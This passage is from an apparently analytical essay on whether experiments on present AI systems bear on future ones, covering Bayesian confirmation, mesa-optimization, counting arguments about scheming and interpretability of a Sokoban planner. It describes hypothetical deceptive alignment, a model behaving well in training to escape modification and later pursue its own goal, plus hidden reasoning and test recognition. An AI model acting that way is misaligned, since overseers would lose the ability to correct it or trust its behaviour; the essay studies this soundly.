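Talk of "a little more reason" invites a calculation. The 2016 paper by Dardashti and colleagues provides one, using Bayesian probability, in which a probability measures how confident somebody should be in a claim and new evidence changes it by a fixed rule. Let *x* be the probability, before any experiment, of the universality claim that very short wavelengths don't significantly affect the radiation. A positive result in the laboratory then raises the probability that Hawking's model is right about black holes by

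*x*(1 − *x*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)(*e*₁ − *e*₀) / [*x*·*e*₁ + (1 − *x*)·*e*₀].

In this simplified notation, *m*₁ is the probability that the model is right about black holes if the universality claim is true, and *m*₀ is that probability if the claim is false. Likewise, *e*₁ and *e*₀ are the probabilities of the laboratory result if the claim is true and if it is false.

The result supports the model whenever *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀, *e*₁ is larger than *e*₀, and *x* is neither 0 nor 1. So we only have to assume that black holes are more likely to fit Hawking's model if short wavelengths are harmless in general, not that they do fit it. That is a much weaker assumption than the one in the original argument. But if *m*₁ equals *m*₀, the expression is zero, however good the experiment is.

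Crowther and colleagues reply that the weaker assumption is still in dispute. They compare two philosophers of mind. The functionalist assigns a probability of 0.75 to the claim that anything with the right organization is conscious, and the dualist assigns it 0.01. If both observe thousands of conscious humans, the model supposedly makes each more confident that a nation with the right organization would be conscious. The dualist would object that observing humans is irrelevant to whether the nation is conscious.

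The objection is reasonable and consistent with the model. A dualist expects humans to be conscious whether or not functionalism is true, so *e*₁ equals *e*₀ and the observations change nothing. The stronger part of their objection concerns *m*₁ − *m*₀. We can use the mathematics to work out what follows from a connection between laboratory and black hole, but not to decide whether the connection exists.

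Two further results concern the choice of experiments. One is that confirmation levels off. Each positive result in a new medium adds some support, but the total can never exceed

(1 − *x*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀).

This is because the experiments provide evidence about black holes only through the universality claim. Once physicists are nearly certain of that claim, testing another fluid adds little evidence, and any doubt about whether the claim is enough to settle the question for black holes remains.

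The other result is that experiments on better-understood analogues provide less support. Physicists understand Bose–Einstein condensates better than superfluid helium-3, so they are more confident in advance that a condensate will behave as its model predicts. Because success with a condensate is less surprising, Dardashti and colleagues infer that an experiment with helium-3 would provide more support, other things being equal. Nappo and Cangiotti consider this bad advice, because experimenters need to understand a medium to tell whether they are measuring the signal they are looking for.

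The theorem also covers fewer cases than the advice. It assumes that *x* is above one half, and its proof raises several probabilities at once, including the probability that the analogue's model holds even if the universality claim is false. If a better understanding of the medium raised only *e*₁, the formula would give *more* support. An experiment gives weaker support when its result was likely even if the claim was false.

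Linnemann and Wüthrich, two of the critics from 2019, returned to the dispute in June 2026. This time they questioned where the starting probabilities come from. They looked at how physicists treat such probabilities when studying gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime from colliding black holes. At first the physicists had little evidence, so they chose starting probabilities that reflected their ignorance, published them, and tested how much the results depended on them. After recording many collisions, they could base the starting probabilities on data, and some conclusions changed. For one event, a mass estimate fell from 45 to 38 times the Sun's mass.

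Linnemann and Wüthrich conclude that when a rise in probability depends heavily on starting values that nobody has much confidence in, it is a reason to investigate further but not confirmation. They add that physicists shouldn't trust the result if *m*₁ − *m*₀ rests on speculative theory. If it rests on a well-tested theory of quantum gravity, physicists can already use that theory to work out whether black holes radiate, so the fluid experiments are redundant.

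### The same calculation for AI

An example with invented numbers shows how this reasoning applies to AI. It uses these letters:

- M is a mechanism, such as a hidden aim that leads a model to deceive its trainers.
- K is a set of training conditions.
- C is the claim that training under K produces M.
- E is the observation of M in a present system that developers trained under K.
- H is a failure of a future system through M.
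- *q* is the probability that the future system meets K.

Suppose that before the experiment the probability of C is 0.3. If C is true, the researchers have a 0.9 chance of observing M. If C is false, they still have a 0.3 chance of reporting it, perhaps because something else produced M or because they misread the model. After a positive result,

P(C|E) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5625.

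So far this concerns only what K does. To get to the future system, let H have probability 0.8 if C is true and the system meets K, and 0.2 otherwise. The 0.8 allows for something that blocks the failure, and the 0.2 for other routes to M. If C and the experiment have no bearing on whether the system meets K, then

P(H) = 0.2 + 0.6 × *q* × P(C).

The experiment raises P(C) by 0.2625, so it raises P(H) by 0.6 × *q* × 0.2625, or 0.1575*q*. The formula for black holes gives the same answer, with 0.6*q* in place of *m*₁ − *m*₀.

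| *q* | P(H) before E | P(H) after E | Upper limit after many positive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last column shows P(H) leveling off. Three independent positive results would raise P(C) to 0.92. With *q* at 0.5, P(H) would then be 0.48, and no number of further experiments could raise it above 0.50. Results from models that share a developer and most of their training data would not be independent, so they would raise P(C) by less.

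The experiment provides no information about *q*. Even if researchers were certain that K produces M in present systems, they would learn nothing about a system that will not meet K. The value of *q* depends on how much future systems will differ from present ones, which researchers dispute. If two people accept every other number in the example, one who sets *q* at 0.1 would raise P(H) by 0.016, and one who sets it at 0.9 would raise it by 0.14. Linnemann and Wüthrich worry about this kind of sensitivity. A researcher could follow the gravitational-wave physicists and report the result for a range of values of *q*.

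The quality of the experiment affects the 0.9 and the 0.3, the chances of a positive report when C is true and when C is false. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in research on misaligned AI, distinguishes behavioral, functional and causal-mechanistic evidence, and asks researchers to write down other explanations for the behavior they see, such as role-play or confusion. Observing M in the sense of the example would require causal-mechanistic evidence. If the researchers had only watched the model's behavior, which role-play could also explain, the chance of a positive report when C is false might be 0.6 instead of 0.3, and P(C|E) would be only 0.39. If they had put M into the model themselves, P(C) would stay at 0.3.

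### Where AI differs from black holes

The physicists are better off in two respects. Black holes exist, and astronomers can observe their effects on stars and gas, whereas the AI systems in question don't exist yet. Physicists also have a precise theory. They can write down the equation that the fluid and the black hole are supposed to share, list the conditions under which the fluid obeys it, and identify exactly where the prediction might fail. Nobody can do this for a claim such as C. A description of K might mention reinforcement learning on long tasks with occasional monitoring, and two researchers could disagree about whether a given system met it. *q* is then uncertain partly because K is vague.

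But AI researchers have some advantages. A physicist will probably never check directly whether short wavelengths are harmless near a large black hole, whereas developers who have built the future system can check from its training whether it met K. For that system, *q* then becomes 0 or 1, as far as the description of K allows, and researchers can begin to look for M itself.

The dilemma about redundancy is also less severe for AI. Physicists who had a theory of how black holes work at the smallest scales would also know whether black holes radiate. But a developer who has already planned the next training run may know that it will meet K without knowing whether K produces M. The experiment is most informative when *q* is 1, where it raises P(H) from 0.38 to 0.54.

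Finally, developers partly choose *q*, whereas nobody can choose what black holes are like. Before the experiment, a developer who planned to train under K could have lowered P(H) by 0.18 by avoiding those conditions. After a positive result, the same decision lowers it by 0.34. Developers may also change *q* in response to the result, although the calculation assumed it would stay fixed. If they reduced it from 1 to 0.3, P(H) would fall to 0.30, lower than before the experiment.

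## Can the theory of mesa-optimization supply the missing mechanism?

To judge whether a future system will share a mechanism with a present one, researchers need a description of the mechanism and some idea of what kind of training produces it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) tried to provide both. They described an inner procedure that a model might learn in training, listed conditions that should favor it, and explained how it could lead the model to deceive its trainers. They ran no experiments, because they expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

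### Search inside a trained model

In this theory, a system is an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A navigation program that compares thousands of routes and picks the shortest is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching earlier, when looking for a design that would hold water.

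Two systems can therefore behave identically even if only one of them is an optimizer. Hubinger called this definition of an optimizer "very mechanistic" on the podcast AXRP (2021). That makes it attractive for mechanism matching, which has to distinguish between systems that behave alike for different reasons.

Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones that do well in training. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimizer* and the training score the *base objective*. The network it finds usually computes an answer without searching, but gradient descent could also find weights that make the network run a search of its own. Such a network is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses to score its options is its *mesa-objective*.

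No programmer writes the mesa-objective. Let *θ* stand for the weights and *π* for a policy, the rule by which a network turns inputs into actions. *O*₁ is the base objective, *O*₂ the mesa-objective, and E an average over situations. Then

training picks *θ* to maximize E[*O*₁(*π*(*θ*))]

the network picks *π*(*θ*) to maximize E[*O*₂(*π* | *θ*)].

*O*₂ doesn't appear in the first line. The mesa-objective affects training only through the behavior it leads to, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behavior in training do equally well on the loss that gradient descent minimizes.

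Suppose engineers train a system to reach the door in a maze, and every door in the training mazes is red. A network that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things would both score perfectly. If the engineers then paint the doors blue and add red objects, the second network will navigate skillfully to a red object instead of the door. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network *pseudo-aligned*.

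"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives several reasons to expect mismatches between a network's objective and the base objective, one of which is that pursuing the base objective directly can take more computation. In the paper's comparison with evolution, which is meant only as an illustration, a child who cared solely about passing on genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. Similarly, a network that pursues a convenient stand-in for the base objective can spend its limited computation on planning instead of on working out what to plan for.

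### When training should favor search

Perfect play at tic-tac-toe takes only a few simple rules, so a network trained on it doesn't need to search. Hubinger and colleagues argued that search becomes worthwhile as situations become more varied, and they sketched a small model to show why.

The model measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Training has *P* bits to spend, and the environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each requiring completely different behavior. Training can tune the network's behavior directly, but then it has to divide its bits among all *N* situations. Alternatively, it can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a network that does *x* bits of search for itself, and that network can devote all *x* bits to whatever situation it is in. Each situation then receives

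(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits in total. The model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this total largest.

With invented values of *P* = 400 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², the best choice of *x* rises with the number of kinds of situation. With two kinds, the best choice is *x* = 1, and search makes almost no difference, since each situation receives 200.5 bits with it and 200 without. With twenty kinds, the best choice is *x* = 10, which gives each situation 25 bits instead of 20. With two hundred, training should use all of *P* for search (*x* = 20), which gives each situation 20 bits, compared with 2 if the network only had ready-made responses.

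Hubinger and colleagues admitted that the model makes many questionable assumptions. It is a hypothesis about what training tends to produce, unlike the theorems other researchers have proved about what capable agents must contain. It also ignores whether gradient descent could produce a network that searches. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a partial search algorithm may be useless, so training might never reach such a network even if that network would score best.

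The paper discusses several other features of training and design:

| Feature | Expected effect on learned search | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure toward simple networks, for example through shared weights | More | A search procedure can be much shorter than a list of the answers it would find |
| Memory for intermediate results | More | A search has longer to run |
| A design that can carry out many kinds of computation | More | Training has more procedures to choose from, including search |
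| Tasks that involve predicting people | More | People often plan, and a network could reuse whatever it has learned about planning |
| A penalty on computing time | Less | Training does more of the work in advance |
| A search algorithm that engineers have built in | Less | A learned search adds little |

Developers know most of these things before they start training. So the theory at least partly describes the training conditions under which the mechanism should arise, and a planned system may or may not meet them.

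### From search to deception

A system can be pseudo-aligned without being deceptive. The maze network that seeks red things would have gone for red things other than the doors during training too, if there had been any. To explain deceptive alignment, Hubinger and colleagues imagined a robot on a grid of nine squares. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. Training covers the first two of five rounds, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, the trainers replace its objective with theirs.

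Suppose the robot has all this information. If it heads for B in the first round, it gets there once and never again. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, nobody changes it, and it can go to B in the remaining three. It therefore serves its bad objective better by behaving well in training.

For this to happen, according to the paper, the system must:

1. have an objective that extends past the next change to its weights,
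2. have some model of the base objective and of the fact that training selects for it, and
3. expect the threat of modification to end at some point.

A robot that cared only about the present round would go straight to B. A robot without any information about training would do the same, because it would see no connection between what it did now and what it could do later. A robot that expected corrections to continue forever would gain nothing by waiting. Because the choice depends on what the robot expects, one that wrongly believed training was over might defect while its trainers were still watching.

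Once a system behaves perfectly for deceptive reasons, gradient descent has little left to correct, so more training of the same kind leaves the mesa-objective roughly as it is. The least certain step is how a system would acquire an objective that extends across updates. Hubinger and colleagues thought the most plausible cause was training that rewards such an objective, for example on tasks where actions have permanent consequences that carry over from one episode to the next.

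### A match with a description

Researchers can use this theory to decide what to look for in a future system. Before training, they can compare the planned tasks and design with the conditions that favor search. After training, they can look inside the network for candidate plans, a process that scores them, and what raises the score. To check for deceptive alignment, they would also look for information about training and an objective that depends on what happens afterwards.

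But researchers are then comparing each system with a description. If somebody finds a mesa-optimizer in a present network, that network fits the theory. The reasons to expect that a future system will fit it too are arguments that certain kinds of training produce search. In the aflatoxin research, scientists could use slices of human liver to compare rats with people. Here only the theory connects present systems with future ones, so a mistake in it would affect every conclusion that depends on that connection.

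This avoids the vicious form of the extrapolator's circle, because the grounds for expecting the mechanism don't come from the experiment, but those grounds are open to question. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, so it would be hard to tell whether a given model is one. They also assumed that a system which searches will pursue a coherent objective, though they noted that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Critics have since attacked both halves of the assumption.

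### Harm without search

*Malign generalization without internal search* (Barnett, 2020) describes a lunar lander that steers by fixed rules. If there is red ground to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. If the red ground is to the right, it swaps these settings, and if it is directly below, it runs both at 35%. These rules work in training, where the landing pad is always red. On a mission where the pad is blue and a crater is red, the lander steers competently into the crater. It makes the same mistake as the network that seeks red things in the maze, but no part of it compares one option with another.

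Barnett thought that such agents could become very capable. The rules could call subroutines that prove theorems or compute the fastest route to Paris. Some subroutines would search, but the fault would lie in the outer rules that determine which subroutines run.

Hubinger replied in the comments that such an agent is still an optimizer, with an objective that changes from case to case. He also thought that a system needs search to become capable enough to be seriously dangerous, though he was "pretty uncertain about that". Barnett answered with the example of a person who has instructions to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Any objective we made up for this person to be maximizing would only repeat the instructions. The disagreement matters in practice because a tool that looks for an objective inside a network might find nothing in the lander. Hubinger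 expected fixed rules like these to be easy to read. He was more worried about a system whose search keeps changing its objective.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, had already objected that the definition was too narrow. A thermostat steers a room toward a temperature without trying out alternatives, and *Selection vs Control* treats this as a type of optimization that the 2019 definition leaves out. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski adds that search has no clear boundary. Systems range from those that try every possible strategy to those that look up what to do in a table. In between, some skip unpromising strategies, some narrow down the answer by repeated halving, and some calculate it directly, as one does with calculus. Demski thinks equally effective systems are equally worrying, wherever they fall in this range.

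A wider definition of mesa-optimization seems right for preventing harm, but it is less useful for matching mechanisms. Demski reports Richard Ngo's objection that the wider category includes any highly competent policy. If all that a present and a future system have in common is that both get results effectively, researchers can't infer much about one from the other.

More usefully here, Demski also suggests asking whether a system represents its objective separately from its knowledge of the world. If it does, it could pursue the same wrong objective in one new situation after another. Otherwise, it may still go wrong in many ways, but there is little reason to expect its errors to all favor the same outcome. Barnett's lander, for example, will fly into red craters, but nothing in its rules would lead it to hide this from the engineers.

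Supporters of the theory have also loosened it. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's five authors, recommends a later post of his own as a complement to it, partly because the post "deemphasises the mechanism of optimisation" (*All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*). *Clarifying mesa-optimization* warns against expecting to find an optimizer module that researchers could separate from the rest of the network.

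### Search without a coherent goal

The other half of the objection is that a system could search for plans without pursuing its objective in any dangerous sense. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, gave the example of a hospital's planning system. A language model proposes several plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. By the 2019 definition, this system is an optimizer whose objective is to avoid lawsuits.

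Belrose and Pope thought that the planning system wouldn't start blackmailing administrators into canceling surgery, even if it considered vastly more plans. Its classifier learned from ordinary plans that did or didn't lead to lawsuits, so an extreme search would turn up plans that exploit the classifier's quirks, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. Such a plan would be a failure, possibly a deadly one, but not an example of scheming.

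The example shows that an inner objective is not enough for scheming, but it doesn't show that a learned objective would always be as shallow as this classifier. A network that had to plan over many steps in a changing environment might need a scoring method that stays accurate for unfamiliar plans. Researchers would have to determine empirically how good such a method would be.

### Can we count the possible goals?

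Even if training produces search, the resulting system is dangerous only if its objective is bad. One argument for expecting a bad objective is that bad objectives outnumber good ones. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that most mesa-objectives that fit the training data would be pseudo-aligned, because only a few would match the base objective everywhere. Joe Carlsmith later gave a version about schemers, meaning models that behave well in training as a way of gaining power later. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to score well now, so a schemer can have almost any such goal, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific one. Since there are more ways to be a schemer, we should expect training to produce one, other things being equal.

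Belrose and Pope replied with a parody of the counting argument. Suppose someone trains a network on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. The share of these that would also get half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. By the same reasoning, the network should never learn to add, but networks trained this way do solve problems they haven't seen.

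Real networks can learn the bad functions, as shown by research from Tom Goldstein and colleagues that Belrose and Pope cite. The researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples and obtained networks that were nearly perfect on the training set but no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks were often close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. Gradient descent therefore passes many bad solutions and ends up at a good one, so its solutions clearly aren't a random sample of those that fit the training data.

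A count of possible goals is only informative if we know how likely each one is. Say there are 99 harmful goals and one intended goal. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of the intended goal is 1%. If training is a thousand times as likely to produce the intended goal as any particular harmful one, the chance is 1,000/1,099, or about 91%, even though the number of goals is the same.

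Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, concluded that counting arguments provide essentially no evidence, and that a valid one would have to measure how much of the space of possible weights leads to scheming. According to Turner, Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid but said his own arguments had always counted settings of the weights, or else programs weighted by their length. A simple function corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one, so that kind of count correctly predicts that networks generalize, and it avoids the parody. But Turner adds that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to carry out the count, and that Hubinger accepts this.

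The comments on Belrose and Pope's essay contain a better reason to think the two cases differ. One commenter described a video game in which a network learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin had always been at the right-hand edge. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels fixed this, even though countless bizarre rules would have fitted the new levels just as well. Another commenter replied that the network couldn't scheme. For a system that could, the best way to serve any goal is to give the right answers until training ends, so every goal fits every training level and moving the coin can't rule any of them out.

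That answer also limits what the parody can show. Good results on new test problems are evidence against overfitting, but a schemer would get good results too. Experiments on generalization show which functions training favors when the candidates behave differently on ordinary tests, but to judge how likely scheming is, we'd need to know which goals training favors when they lead to the same behavior on those tests. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Nobody has measured anything that would support either so precise a figure or a high one.

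Turner's own conclusion was narrower. It covered models trained to predict text and then lightly adjusted with human ratings, and it excluded systems deliberately trained to act as agents. A commenter asked about training powerful AIs for a very long time, with deep step-by-step reasoning and rewards for outcomes, until they learned to pursue goals in all sorts of circumstances. Turner agreed that this would be risky, because training for agency may well produce it. DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in 2025, acquired its reasoning abilities mainly through reinforcement learning, so Turner's reassurance doesn't obviously extend to models like it.

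### A planner in a puzzle game

Hubinger and colleagues had no example of a mesa-optimizer that had arisen through training. In 2023 von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can provide one. A transformer can learn to perform linear regression on a series of examples in its input, which means finding the straight line that fits them with the smallest squared error and using it to predict the next value. The squared error would then be the mesa-objective. But fitting a line involves no actions or plans, so this was very different from the behavior of the agents that had caused the concern.

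Stronger evidence came from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a network that runs through its three layers three times before every move and carries its results forward to the next move. The network has no built-in search or model of the game, but it plays as if it plans. Showing it the opening position ten times before its first move gives it extra time to compute and raises its solve rate by 4.7%.

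*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained on a box-pushing game was really planning. To qualify, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal numbers for each square and predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These did far better than classifiers that saw only the board, and their combined predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the researchers could see the network start planning a shorter route, reject it as impossible and plan a longer one. When they changed the plan inside the network, the agent's actions changed too.

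In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of how a network of this design builds its plans. The network keeps 96 grids of numbers, called channels, whose cells correspond to the squares of the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers named path channels, high numbers mark the squares from which a box or the agent will move in a given direction. The other 37 mostly contain the positions of objects and short-term information such as the next move.

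The network starts a path at each box and target, and its weights extend these paths a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. An obstacle produces a negative number that spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps, so that another route can take over. When two routes for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

To check that the plans matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what particular channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing this from the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of channels explains only part of the difference, because erasing 37 random path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The researchers also made the agent take a different move of their choosing in 88% of attempts by rewriting the channels for box and agent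 movement. They found the same kinds of channels, and the same ways of extending paths and choosing between them, in four more networks with different random starting weights.

The researchers understood the network well enough to improve it by hand. It had trained only on 10×10 boards, but when they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, it solved a 40×40 level. They concluded that agentic mesa-optimizers exist.

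### What the planner is evidence for

Whether the network meets the 2019 definition depends on how strictly we read it. The network builds candidate paths, abandons bad ones and keeps the stronger of two competing paths, which is a kind of search. But it doesn't score each complete plan and compare the scores, so it belongs somewhere in the middle of Demski's range.

The objective is also only partly explicit. In training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, which should make it prefer short routes, and it does. Yet the path channels don't represent length. The network usually chooses a short route because the route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. A search of the network for a representation of its goal would find the targets but not the preference for short routes. The mismatch with the training reward is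 harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that part of what a system pursues can be built into how it searches.

The result strengthens the theory. Nobody put the planner into the network, so the experiment avoids the main weakness of model organisms as evidence about what training produces. The network also meets several of the conditions Hubinger and colleagues listed. It trained on many different levels, it has memory, and it applies the same weights to every square, which favors compact procedures.

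This finding is weaker support for the list of conditions itself. Taufeeque and colleagues chose this network because earlier studies had consistently found that it plans, so it isn't a fair sample of networks that meet the conditions. We also can't tell which conditions made the difference. To find out, researchers could train similar networks with fewer distinct levels, or without memory, and see whether the paths still appear. If the planner disappeared when the theory predicts it should, that would be much better evidence about what future training will produce than finding a planner in more copies of the same network.

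The planner provides almost no evidence about deceptive alignment. It has no hidden goal that conflicts with its training. It solves one level at a time, nothing in its task gives it a reason to influence later changes to its weights, and it has no information that it is in training. Someone who was unsure whether ordinary training could produce internal planning should now be much more confident that it can, but should hardly change their estimate of how often training produces an aim that the trainers don't want.

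### Planning in words

Language models are harder to study than the Sokoban network. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhyme words before it begins the second line of a rhyming couplet, and that suppressing one of them changes how the line ends. This is planning within the network's own computation, but Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations hold only for the prompts the researchers examined, while an analysis of the weights covers every input. When they published their Sokoban results, they considered it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

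Language models now do much of their planning in the chain of thought. Bush and colleagues compare how the Sokoban network revises its plans with how DeepSeek-R1 corrects itself partway through its written reasoning. Do the two share a mechanism?

Suppose a model repairing a program writes down three possible repairs, works out what each would break, and picks the safest. This is a search, because the model judges candidate plans against a standard and chooses one. The search is internal, and so fits the definition, if the system includes the text the network has written. If the system is only the network, the search is spread over thousands of forward passes, each of which may only continue a line of reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues expected memory for intermediate results to favor search, and a chain of thought provides such memory, although they were thinking of memory inside the network.

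The objective makes a bigger difference. The Sokoban network acquired its goal from training. In the repair example, the standard for judging the plans comes from the user's request, and a different request would give the model a different standard. To that extent the model's mechanism is not the one in the theory, although the model still searches. The danger that Hubinger and colleagues described would return if training had also given the model a preference of its own that affected its judgments. The objective would then be at least partly in the weights, even though the search was in the text. For example, the model might regularly rate a repair as safer when that repair left it with more access to the computer, whatever the user had asked for.

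Researchers can test for this in present models. They can change the request and see whether the model's choices change to match or keep the same bias. They can stop the model from writing anything before it answers and see how much it can still plan. They can also edit the written comparison so that it favors a different repair. If the model still picks the original one, the text didn't determine its choice, and researchers would have to look for the reason in the weights.

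The answer affects which present systems are relevant to a given worry. The Sokoban planner is a reasonable source system for planning inside a network, but a poor one for planning in writing. One commenter on Turner's essay expected scheming to appear in a chain of thought before it appeared within a single forward pass.

For models that plan in writing, some of the conditions for deceptive alignment may be easier to meet than they looked in 2019. Hubinger and colleagues imagined a system that learns about its own situation from the data on AI it receives to forecast technology stocks. A language model can learn from ordinary text how developers train and test such models, and classifiers can already separate test prompts from real ones using present models' activations. It remains hardest to assess whether training gives a model an objective that extends past the next change to its weights.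 A language model can write about the distant future whenever a prompt calls for it, so researchers can't infer such an objective merely from long-term plans in its chain of thought.

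## What if future systems are built on different principles?

Experiments on a language model that plans in writing are informative about a future system only if that system plans in a similar way. Thane Ruthenis argued in 2023 that an AI able to cause a catastrophe by its own scheming won't be like a language model at all. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Ruthenis pointed out that the word "AI" has covered very different programs. Nobody would study the hand-written opponents in a computer game from 2000, or a network from 2010 that reads handwritten digits, to find out which algorithms a language model runs. Ruthenis thought language models could be just as poor a guide to AGI.

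### One source of safety and weakness

Ruthenis defined the feared systems as ones that, like humans, can model the world, choose actions for their consequences and plot in private, but that have far more processing power and different values. The classic arguments about catastrophe concern systems of this kind, so the good behavior of a system without these abilities isn't evidence against those arguments.

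Some researchers had argued that language models contain no hidden plotter. They thought training couldn't produce one either, because gradient descent would weaken any part of the network that worked out how to fool the trainers and strengthen parts that simply did what the trainers wanted. Ruthenis agreed with them about language models but drew a different conclusion:

1. Any system with general intelligence can plot as humans do.
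2. Language models, however large, can't plot as humans do.
3. So language models, however large, won't have general intelligence.

The optimists accepted the second premise and inferred that AGI would be safe too, which makes sense only if the first premise is false. Ruthenis defended the first premise mainly by pointing out that humans, the only generally intelligent beings we know of, can plot. Ruthenis also had a theory of why general intelligence and the ability to plot go together, but admitted that rival theories treat them as separable and that nobody had decisive evidence.

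The argument led to two forecasts. One was that language models would not develop schemes of their own, even if developers made them a thousand times larger, as long as the training setup stayed the same. (Ruthenis still worried about people misusing them, for example for mass surveillance.) The other was that they would not do anything "really interesting", such as inventing whole new fields of science by themselves. Both forecasts were based on the models' lack of human-like agency, so a developer who overcame the limit on ability would also remove the reason to expect the models not to scheme. The leading companies were trying to overcome that limit.

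Ruthenis described how this could happen by accident. A developer correctly works out that present networks don't scheme, and remembers the conclusion but not what it depended on. Later the developer finds a limitation in the design and fixes it with a small change. The result still looks like a language model, so nobody notices that the change has invalidated the earlier reasoning. The new system does scheme, and nobody has built tools to look for that.

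Ruthenis's argument is mainly a reason not to take comfort from present models. If a present model started plotting in pursuit of its own goals, it would meet Ruthenis's definition of the feared systems, and studying it would be very informative. "Nearly no data" was therefore a judgment about the models of 2023, which later models could make obsolete.

### Agents that reason in text

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised two objections in the comments. The first was that AI doesn't have to be smarter than people to transform the world. Well-aligned systems with human-level abilities, running cheaply at a hundred times human speed, could do far more alignment research in a year than people have ever done. So the first systems that matter may resemble present ones more than a superintelligence would.

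The second was that a language model might become a powerful agent while each forward pass stayed weak. Such an agent would work out the consequences of its actions in its chain of thought, where people could read them. If it also couldn't hide messages in that text, it would be incapable of deceptive alignment and most other feared kinds of scheming. Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 15% that AI could automate research and development in this way.

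Ruthenis replied that a system able to automate all research but unable to reason about consequences isn't a coherent idea. Greenblatt basically agreed, and said that the agent as a whole would reason about consequences but could do so only in words. Both accepted something close to the first premise, but they disagreed about whether an agent could meet its requirement by writing its reasoning down. If it could, present language models would be reasonable source systems.

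Another commenter thought that 15% was too low. Developers prefer networks that do many calculations in parallel because they are faster to train, but such designs limit how much a single forward pass can work out. Theoretical results also show that a longer chain of thought lets a transformer solve harder problems. The commenter compared this to people who do nearly all their conscious thinking as inner speech, and who might be excellent researchers but hopeless at scheming if they couldn't talk to themselves about it. A third commenter agreed that a reliable chain of thought would be very good news, but said that developers weren't on course to get one by default. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to recognize tests without mentioning them in its reasoning, so developers can't take this reliability for granted.

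Ruthenis accepted that language models with extra machinery might become agents. Developers were already building *scaffolds*, programs that call a model repeatedly, store its notes and give it tools. But Ruthenis expected this approach to need so much computing power that somebody would find a better architecture before it produced a general intelligence. Ruthenis called this a hunch, based partly on the repeated failures of AutoGPT, an early scaffold.

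### How much is "nearly no data"?

Alex Turner objected that Ruthenis seemed very confident about the internal workings of systems nobody had built. Ruthenis answered that neither side could settle the matter without an AGI to study or a formal theory of one, but that answer doesn't support the essay's title. In the earlier calculation, the value of a present experiment depended on *q*, the probability that the future system meets the conditions under which the mechanism arose. If nobody knows whether future systems will resemble language models, *q* should be somewhere in the middle, and evidence from language models should be discounted. That evidence counts for almost nothing only if *q* is close to zero, and someone who thinks nobody knows what future systems will be like can't be sure that it is.

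Ruthenis argued that we should assume by default that language models and AGI are different kinds of system, and that anyone who thinks otherwise bears the burden of proof. Ruthenis also held that developers should not test a larger model with a new architecture until they could rigorously prove that it wouldn't be a superhuman AGI bent on causing extinction. Turner thought this standard was far too high, despite putting the chance of a huge catastrophe on the current course at 5–15%. Turner expected the danger to come from scaffolds and similar structures, and companies to deal with problems as they appeared. A burden of proof may be a sensible rule for deciding what to build, because one of the two possible mistakes would do far more harm than the other, but it isn't evidence about what future systems will be like.

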